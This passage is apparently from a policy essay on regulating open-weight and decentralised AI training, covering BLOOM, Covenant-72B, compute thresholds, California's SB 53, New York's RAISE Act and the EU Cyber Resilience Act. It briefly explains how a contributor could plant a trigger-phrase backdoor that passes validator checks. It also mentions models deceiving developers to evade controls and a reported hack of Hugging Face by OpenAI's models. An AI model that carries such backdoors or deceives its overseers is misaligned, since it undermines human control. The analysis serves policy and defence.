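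BLOOM, a multilingual model released in July 2022, was built by a decentralised team but trained on one supercomputer. It came from BigScience, a research collaboration that began with a grant of time on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022, *BigScience*) traced direct contributions to 365 of them. Participants formed 30 working groups, made decisions by consensus and wrote an ethical charter. Because the weights stayed on one supercomputer during training, the collaboration could have tested the finished model before anyone else had it. It released the model under a Responsible AI License, which sets terms for later use (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). Its evaluation groups studied the model's general abilities, languages and fairness, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon, which developers rarely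 checked in 2022.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "decentralised" for training on community computers without a central coordinator, and its authors knew of no run that fully qualified. Covenant-72B probably doesn't qualify either, because its team extended the training schedule when too few contributors joined, adjusted it again when progress stalled, and trained the chat version outside the network. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience, the latter trained on the Psyche network, were even more centralised because they accepted only approved contributors.

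### Where the burden comes from

BigScience never became a legal entity, mainly because setting one up would have taken too long. Akiki and colleagues think the informality helped, since people could join without formal approval from their employers. But the project could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as licence fees. It also had no senior officer who could have signed a statement like the one SB 1047 would have required. The obvious candidate to sign instead was Hugging Face, which hosted the collaboration and lent it staff to meet deadlines. But a company might well have declined to host the project if it expected to be fined for other people's work.

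Covenant AI and Pluralis are companies, so this difficulty is smaller for them, though it can still be hard to tell who controls a network. In April 2026 Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused a Bittensor co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network behind a formal arrangement of three managers and of cutting off payments to Covenant's part of it. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied he could suspend payments. Even with this dispute unresolved, a regulator could have started by questioning at least Dare and Steeves.

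Unknown contributors make it harder to vouch for what went into a model. A company can also have a disloyal employee, but it knows who its employees are. Covenant's validator checked whether each contributor's changes improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. Contributors lost points if their changes helped more on random text than on their assigned share, because they had probably not trained on that share. The system also rescaled the changes so that nobody could dominate a round with an abnormally large one. These checks are good at catching people who skip the work, but they might miss someone who does the work and also plants a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. A backdoor need not make the model's ordinary predictions worse. Casper and colleagues warn that a single actor has more chances to plant one when a model passes through many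 hands.

A demonstration before release also assumes that someone can still keep the weights private. Every Covenant contributor held the current weights throughout the run and could have posted a copy. The run had 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, and contributors received a slightly better model each round, so withholding the final version would have achieved little. The organisers could instead have tested the model each time its total training compute doubled and stopped the run if the result was bad, although contributors would have kept the last version they received.

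Pluralis's design avoids this problem because no contributor has the whole model. But someone has to put the stages together, and doing so gives them much of the control that a decentralised project is supposed to avoid. Avraham and colleagues also describe work on making the weights impossible to extract from the network. Such a model would hardly be open-weight, and outside testers could not simply download it.

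Dangerous-capability tests need specialists and some secrecy. Most of BigScience's contributors were volunteers who fitted the work around other deadlines, and they kept their working documents in a shared online folder that was readable by default. An open folder is fine for a list of data sources, but not for notes on growing a pathogen or test questions that must stay out of future training data. A project could set up a small closed group to run these tests, but a network of anonymous accounts has no obvious way to vet the group's members.

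Outsiders can modify a released model whether it came from a company or a decentralised project. A company is usually still around to track what happens to its model, but a volunteer project may have disbanded. For example, BigScience held its closing workshop more than a month before it released BLOOM, although several working groups continued.

### The same test on a smaller budget

Much of the cost of a safety demonstration doesn't depend on the size of the project. For example, an expert who writes questions about laboratory work charges a poorly funded developer as much as a wealthy one.

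Developers rarely publish what their evaluations cost, so the table below uses two assumed figures. The lower, $200,000, is roughly what O'Brien and colleagues say the WMDP datasets and tests cost to make. The higher, $1 million, is the bottom of the seven-figure range OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker's computing budget.

The training budgets are also estimates. The table uses an assumed $200 million for a leading company's model, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues give. Le Scao and colleagues report that training BLOOM took 1,082,990 computing hours, or about $2.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributors per round with eight chips each, which gives about 295,000 chip-hours, or $1.2 million at an assumed $4 an hour.

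| Model | Estimated training budget | Share taken by $200,000 of tests | Share taken by $1 million of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's model | $200 million | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| BLOOM | $2.2 million | 9% | 46% |
| Covenant-72B | $1.2 million | 17% | 85% |

Either sum would be negligible for the leading company, but the higher one would nearly double the cost of Covenant-72B. BigScience was worse off than the table suggests, because its grant came as computing time and it had no money to pay testers. The start-ups could more easily afford these sums. Kryś and colleagues report that by mid-2025 Pluralis had raised $7.6 million, Prime Intellect $20 million and Nous Research $50 million. One million dollars is 13% of what Pluralis had raised and 2% of what Nous Research had.

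Some kinds of evidence do cost less for smaller projects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering hazardous biology out of the training data took less than 1% of the training compute. For BLOOM, that would have cost about $20,000, plus the volunteers' time. In the stepwise testing Mougan and colleagues describe, a weak model might never need the expensive tests. The full cost would fall on small projects whose models did well, which are the models most worth testing.

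As Mougan and colleagues apply proportionality, a project can ask for leniency because it has little money. Its contributors' anonymity is a weaker reason for leniency, because the organisers chose to allow it.

### Whether present law covers these projects

The burden is mostly hypothetical so far, because these models are too small for the laws that require a safety assessment. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The estimates below are therefore six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

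| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.26 times | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 0.6 times | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9 times | 2.9% | 0.3% |
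| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.9 times | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8 times | 4.8% | 0.5% |

Three of the five models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^23 training operations for general-purpose models, but a commercial supplier of an open model has to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Covenant AI might well count as commercial. BigScience probably would not have, and it released BLOOM before the EU AI Act existed.

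None of the models was trained with close to 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The threshold in SB 1047 and in the later disclosure laws of California and New York is higher, at 10^26. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but it has little reason to choose one of these. Covenant-72B scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and much stronger open models are already available to anyone who wants to misuse one.

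### What growth would change

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the training compute of decentralised projects has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold a year for frontier models. At that rate, successors to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 operations about a year after it and 10^26 about nine months after that.

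The trend is unlikely to be that smooth, because a network has to find enough machines. Epoch AI used past projects to gauge the limits. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model with about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. An AI network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade. But even the Folding@home figure is twice the EU threshold, so a large volunteer project could face the full duties without reaching the frontier.

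A compute threshold is also somewhat unfair to these projects, because training over slow connections wastes some compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which spreading the work over eight nodes was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. It extrapolates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute for the same performance. If so, a network that used 10^25 operations would produce a model about as good as one a data centre could train with 1.7 × 10^24. The penalty may be shrinking, since Avraham and colleagues say Pluralis-8B came close to an equivalent model trained centrally.

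A compute threshold is much too lenient when a group starts from somebody else's model. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, for which more than 800 nodes helped train an existing open model, QwQ-32B, to reason better. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original, but they think this later stage of training is particularly well suited to decentralised networks. GLM-5.3 became far better at hacking during the same stage. If a network did something similar with a leading open model, it might produce one of the most dangerous models available while using far too little compute to count as a provider under the EU's working test.

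A threshold based on capability would deal with both problems. It would exempt a large but mediocre volunteer model and cover a small project that had made a strong model dangerous. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold, so even harmless projects would bear some cost. Cheap screening tests would keep that cost low for most of them.

### Who could share the work

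A sponsor such as a university, foundation or public body could provide most of what a loosely organised project lacks. It could sign the documents, employ a few testers and hold the final weights until the test results were available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released its weights, data and training code. An organisation with that much responsibility can evidently still be very open. The EU already has a lighter version of the sponsor's role for ordinary software, called the open-source steward.

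Public computing grants are a convenient way to require and fund safety evaluations. The French bodies that gave BigScience its computing time could have made an evaluation a condition of the grant and paid for it from the same budget. Such a condition would not apply to networks that pay their contributors in cryptocurrency. It would also give a sponsor who can hold back the weights the kind of power that some contributors joined decentralised projects to escape.

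Shared testing would reduce the cost most directly. A public laboratory that spent $1 million a year on specialists and secure facilities and tested 20 models would spend $50,000 per model, or about 2% of BLOOM's estimated training budget. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test open models after release, so the expertise exists. Capacity is a bigger worry because the AI Office's evaluation unit is so small. A decentralised project could lose contributors during a long wait for testing, since they leave when there is nothing to do. The project would also need someone who could hand over the weights in confidence and act on a bad result.

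A project that adapts an existing model could reuse the safety evidence for that model. If the original developer's worst-case fine-tuning found little risk, a group that makes smaller changes with less money and weaker data can reasonably rely on that result. This reasoning fails once the group does more than the original testers tried. Test results for GLM-5.2 would have been badly misleading as evidence that GLM-5.3 was safe, although both models had the same base.

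Reuse doesn't help a project that trains from scratch, as Covenant AI and BigScience did. Such a project can instead make the marginal-risk comparison, which takes few resources if the tests are public. As long as decentralised models trail other open models by years, that comparison may be all these projects need.

Hosting sites could also do some of the testing. Hugging Face, a company with a legal address, could screen models before listing them. It couldn't examine them all, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It could test only models above a certain size or those that become popular, although by then many people would have copies. A host has little reason to pay for this when the law treats the developer as the provider. And in a run like Covenant's, the contributors would already have the model before a host could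 refuse to list it.

### Danger does not depend on who built the model

The best argument against exempting decentralised projects is that an attacker can do the same harm with equally dangerous weights whether a company or a network of hobbyists published them. If the hobbyists lack money, staff or a legal entity, that is a good reason to help them produce safety evidence, but it doesn't show what their model can do.

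An exemption for decentralised training would also be easy to abuse. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud providers so that no part of it attracts attention. A company could recruit nominal volunteers to run its software and then claim the exemption. A regulator might take years to prove that the training was not really decentralised, given how hard it is to tell who controls Bittensor.

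Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They mention real benefits, such as less concentration of power and training on private data that never leaves its owner, and they recommend judging these models by their marginal risk. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind and defences improve. This is sensible, but the same reasoning would apply to a company's model that was equally far behind. A rule based on capability would allow today's decentralised models without any provision for decentralisation.

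The harder objection is that nobody could enforce such a rule against a network with no one in charge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's view that governing AI computing in general would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His view may become true of networks of home computers, but it was not true of Covenant-72B, whose contributors each needed eight expensive chips and exchanged their work through storage accounts at a single company, Cloudflare. A government that wanted evidence from a network like that could ask the chip and storage suppliers to require it before training began, when there would be no weights to leak.

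## Disclosure laws in California and New York

The disclosure laws of California and New York begin to apply at 10^26 training operations, and none of the decentralised projects comes near that threshold. Above it, developers must publish information about a model but do not have to prove that its risks are acceptable. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law exempts open-weight models. Both define deploying a model to include making it available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment.

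### How New York came to follow California

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He based it on the advice of experts Newsom had convened, and they recommended an approach of "trust, but verify", according to his office's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them.

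New York's original bill was much closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the original text with a version that closely follows SB 53 and contains no such prohibition.

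The amendment also changed the definition of a large company, which now depends on revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This matters for open-weight start-ups, which can spend heavily on computing long before they earn much.

### What developers must publish

Both laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

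SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased weights. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer has to report only basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Developers may publish the report at the same time as the weights.

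A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid might therefore not count if a hacker closely directed GLM-5.3 throughout. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because deliberate misuse is one of their main dangers.

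The definition leaves less room for arguments about marginal risk. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by pointing to information already available from rival open models. That comparison was the core of Thinking Machines' case for Inkling.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

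Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state, whatever their revenue. There are four kinds:

- death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights, or by their unauthorised modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

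These definitions fit open-weight models badly. An open licence authorises modification, so the first definition would rarely apply once the weights are published. The last concerns the developer's own controls, which downloaded copies do not have. The developer also has to discover an incident before it can report one.

The laws differ in the following ways. The New York provisions come from the amended text published by the New York State Senate.

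| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks | No whistleblower section |
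| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years and share the cost of oversight |

California's whistleblower protection could be valuable before an open release, when a warning can still make a difference. A covered employee can report alarming test results to the attorney general, and the company is barred from retaliating. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

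### Three open-weight developers

Suppose three developers publish the weights of new models. The first is a large company that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model and has $5 billion in annual revenue. The second is a start-up that used 2 × 10^26 operations and has raised $2 billion from investors, but has $80 million in revenue. The third is a volunteer project that used 5 × 10^23 operations, about as many as Covenant-72B.

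| | Large company | Well-funded start-up | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow one | Not required | Not required |
| Report with the model | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | Basic facts only | Not required |
| Incident reports | Required | Required | Not required |
| Fines under the main penalty clauses | Yes | No | No |

Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up with $2 billion in the bank can publish a frontier model without disclosing whether it tested for biological risks. It still cannot legally make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses for such statements cover only large developers. This spares young companies paperwork, but an attacker gains just as much from a start-up's weights as from a large company's.

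The volunteers would need about 200 times as much computing before either law applied. Having no legal entity would not then exempt them from New York's law, which defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

Someone who fine-tunes a large company's open model appears to have no duties under either law unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations, because both laws define a frontier developer by the amount of computing that the person has used or intends to use. SB 1047 would have set that limit at 3 × 10^25.

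### Releasing a model despite a high published risk

Neither law prohibits a large company from publishing a model's weights after finding, and accurately reporting, that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The release would violate either law only if it conflicted with the company's own framework.

If a company commits in its framework to withholding the weights of any model above a certain threshold and then releases them, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The company may have complied fully if the framework requires only that senior managers weigh the risks against the benefits. It can also change the framework before releasing the weights. Both laws allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of a loosened rule only after the weights were out.

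The fine is also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.5% of a $200 million training budget, so a company could treat it as a cost of release. Damage to its reputation might worry the company more.

### The case for disclosure without approval

Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules while drawing on developers' expertise. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

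This argument's strength is that an approval system needs a pass mark, and there is no agreed one for open-weight models. Under a disclosure law, developers can try different methods, and the state can later adopt those that work.

Disclosure can still put pressure on a developer. The framework makes a voluntary promise a legal duty, so the attorney general can sue a company that tests less than it promised. Someone injured by a model could cite the published assessment in an ordinary negligence case to show what the company knew. A hospital can refuse to buy from a developer that reports no outside testing. Legislators can use the reports to revise the law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year.

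Open weights and mandatory reports work better together than either does alone, because outside researchers can check a company's report that fine-tuning did not make its open model dangerous. A contrary result would give the attorney general something to investigate, though it would not prove that the company lied, and both laws protect reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Three objections

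Critics object that developers write the standards they have to meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Supporters can reply that the law fixes the subjects a framework must cover, which makes weak frameworks easier to spot. But enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

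In a February 2026 dispute, for example, the blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (Intelligibberish, 2026) alleged that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk without following the safety plan that the rating triggered. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of its framework. Whichever reading is right, a company that writes its own rules has a good chance of finding an ambiguity in them.

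A second concern is that developers have to publish only summaries of their assessments, and may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so a court might eventually see it. These rules help after a dispute, but they don't help an outsider judge a model when it is released. SB 53 also might not have made OpenAI publish the thresholds METR wanted for gpt-oss, because a framework can describe how a company sets its thresholds without giving the scores that would cross them.

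The most important objection to relying on disclosure for open-weight models is that nobody can undo the release of their weights. A worrying report published alongside the weights will inform decisions about later models, as supporters can point out, but it comes too late to prevent that release.

A staged release would help somewhat. Offering a hosted model to customers already counts as deployment, so a large developer that hosted its model before releasing the weights, as Z.AI did, would have to publish its assessment before the weights came out. But that assessment might rely on the host's filters, and neither law clearly requires a new report when the developer later publishes the weights of the same model. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to publish a separate report, covering modified copies of the model, several weeks before they release the weights.

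### California's first year

Only California's law, SB 53, has a track record so far, and most of it is confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, instructs large developers to submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 exempts those summaries and all incident reports from public-records requests. The office's anonymised annual reports on incidents begin in 2027.

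The law's first major test was the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

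Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law may not have covered the hack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual injury, death or catastrophic damage. For the fourth, officials must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether its behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they often can't do without the information a report is supposed to provide. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. For an open-weight developer, that could include discovering a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards.

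The public learned about the hack mainly because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI also let outside investigators in, on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack, but by early December there was no public sign of a penalty under SB 53.

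### Federal efforts to override the states

Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California passed SB 53 (Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). In late 2025 Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The order cannot by itself repeal either state's law.

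The current threat to these disclosure laws is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would, for three years, override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and the new Congress begins on 3 January. If it passed as drafted, courts might have to decide which parts of a disclosure law regulate development and which regulate release.

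Both state laws let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with their own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress removed the state duties without creating federal ones, the federal testing scheme would not fill the gap, because it is voluntary and apparently exempts open models.

### Who checks, who can stop a release and who answers

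These laws rely on companies' summaries of their own tests, and neither requires an outside audit. California's attorney general can sue over false statements and broken promises, but the state has no duty to repeat a developer's tests. New York may check more closely, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers will fund, can write rules that require further reporting.

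Neither act lets officials block the release of a model because it is dangerous. New York does prohibit large developers from deploying a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not the model's safety.

Other laws still mostly govern liability for harm. The disclosure laws penalize a large developer for breaking its reporting duties or its own framework, whether or not anyone is hurt. New York's law creates no right for victims to sue, and expressly lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible. Developers will often be able to make that argument when a stranger has altered the weights. Hochul mentioned incident reports about modified models in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the law's final text has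 no separate rule for them.

California may soon go beyond disclosure. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would have state-assigned evaluators examine large developers' models and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. It would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one (Lost Coast Outpost 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*). Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) thinks the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. For an open-weight model, the power to suspend a release would be useful only if the evaluators finished before the developer published the weights.

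## Open-source stewards under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The disclosure laws of California and New York set a developer's duties by its computing and revenue, mostly regardless of how a project is organised. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers the security of software and connected devices, does take organisation into account. It places light duties on "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support a free program without selling it. No other law comes closer to setting duties for an open AI model that no company owns. But the act deals with security flaws, which developers can usually repair, and a model's dangerous capabilities are harder to fix.

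### Contributors, stewards and manufacturers

Suppose a student improves an open-source compression program, a foundation runs the project, and a company sells a router that contains the program. The student has no duties under the act, because it does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source software that is not their responsibility. The foundation is probably a steward. The company is a manufacturer and must show that the whole router is secure, including the compression program.

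A company can also be the manufacturer of free software if it makes money from the software, for example by selling support at a profit or by collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software. Donations that only cover costs and financial support from a company do not make a project commercial.

Before selling a product, a manufacturer must assess its security risks, write technical documentation, check that the product meets the act's requirements and sign a declaration that it does. The manufacturer must then deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A manufacturer that breaks these rules faces fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

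Most manufacturers can do the assessment themselves, but an outside body has to examine some "important" products, such as firewalls, before they go on sale. A manufacturer of open-source software can skip this examination if it publishes its technical documentation. The act therefore accepts disclosure in place of an independent check, though the manufacturer still has to do the assessment. This is reasonable for a firewall, because outsiders can read the code alongside the documentation and the manufacturer can fix the flaws they find. It would be a poor arrangement for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a flaw in the assessment might be found only after the weights had been released.

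### The steward's duties

A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that an individual cannot be a steward. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, most open-source projects have no steward because no company or foundation supports them.

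The steward must write a security policy that encourages developers to build secure software, handle vulnerabilities well and share what they learn. It must cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the act and show them the policy on request. It must also report when attackers exploit a vulnerability in software it helps develop, and when a severe security incident affects the systems it provides for development.

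The steward has 24 hours after learning of such an event to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, these reports go to a national response team through a single platform that ENISA runs.

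Stewards do not have to show that the software is secure, and they may not put the EU's CE conformity mark on it. If a steward neglects its duties, the authorities can order it to correct the problem but cannot fine it. The exemption from fines makes sense for a charity that gives software away, because it might stop doing so if it faced a large fine, but it also means that a careless steward risks little beyond its reputation.

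The act applies in stages. The rules for the bodies that examine products took effect on 11 June 2026, and manufacturers had to start reporting on 11 September. Most of the rest, including the article on stewards, applies from 11 December 2027. On that wording, stewards do not have to report until then, but ENISA lists their reporting duties beside those of manufacturers without giving a separate date. It would be sensible for a foundation to have its reporting process ready now.

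### How foundations have responded

Open-source foundations at first opposed the draft law. In the open letter *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Eclipse Foundation and eleven other organisations called the draft an unnecessary economic and technological risk to the EU. After legislators added the steward category, the foundations turned to helping projects comply. In April 2024 the Eclipse Foundation announced that it was developing security processes with six others, including the Apache, Python and Rust foundations. It later started a working group on the act, whose members include Microsoft, Siemens and Red Hat.

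OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* advises foundations to identify which legal entity is responsible for each project, publish its contact details and decide in advance who will make reporting decisions. In July 2026, the Commission published guidance with 67 examples, but it is not legally binding (cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026)). Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* welcomed the guidance for answering many of the questions developers had been asking.

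The foundations are most hopeful about a voluntary attestation scheme, which the act allows the Commission to create. Manufacturers must take care that the free components in their products are secure, so the volunteers behind a popular program may get the same questions from hundreds of companies. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) gives the working group's view that one reusable attestation could answer them all, and that manufacturers could help pay for the security work behind it. The group wants a free basic level and no penalty for projects that decline to take part.

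That last condition may be hard to keep. A manufacturer choosing between two similar components will probably prefer the one with an attestation, so maintainers of small projects could feel obliged to get one. The Commission had not published the details of a scheme when the group issued its statement in April.

### How open-source projects find and fix flaws

The act relies on existing open-source practices. Other developers can read a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it, and anyone can read the finished code.

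A researcher who finds a security flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers. They prepare a fix, and the two sides publish the flaw and the fix together, often by an agreed deadline. This process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives users a fix at about the time attackers learn of the flaw. The flaw gets a number in a public database, so a hospital's technicians can check whether they run an affected version. Under the act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

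Developers also sign releases with a secret cryptographic key. A user can check the signature to confirm that a file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since.

The xz backdoor of 2024 showed how these practices can both fail and succeed. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attackers, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could have let the attackers run commands on many Linux servers.

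Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz, warned Linux distributors and published his findings on 29 March. The distributors quickly went back to older versions of xz. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, so it seems to have done little harm.

Openness helped Freund because he could study the build instructions and compare the release with the project's public code. But the backdoor had passed through the project's maintenance because the attacker, Jia Tan, was one of the maintainers. Part of it was in test files that looked like meaningless data, and the script that activated it was only in the release package, which Jia Tan had signed with a valid signature. Public code made the backdoor possible to find, but Freund, who was outside the project,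 looked only because he was observant and had some luck.

The Cyber Resilience Act might not have prevented this. xz was a volunteer project without a foundation, so it would probably have had no steward. Companies that sold products containing xz would have had to check it. But one of the checks the act suggests is whether a component receives regular security updates, and an attacker posing as a diligent maintainer would have passed it.

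### Why weights are harder to inspect and repair

The technology companies that signed Microsoft's letter on open weights argue that many researchers can examine an open model and find its faults. Anyone can indeed test the model's behaviour by running it, but *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) notes that people cannot read a model's parameters as they can read source code. Weights are more like the test files in xz than the code around them. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may show that billions of numbers have changed slightly, without showing what the model has learned.

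Repair is also less precise for models than for conventional software. Once Freund had found the backdoor in xz, distributors could remove it by going back to an earlier version. A model's knowledge of virology has no such clear location, and attempts to scramble it with circuit breaking were easy to undo.

An even greater difference is that a person misusing a model does not want it fixed. The owner of a vulnerable server has good reason to update it, because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack benefits from its dangerous capability, and will keep the old weights if the developer publishes a safer version. The act's definition of an exploited vulnerability reflects ordinary software. It requires that an attacker used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, so it does not cover a criminal who runs a model on his own computer.

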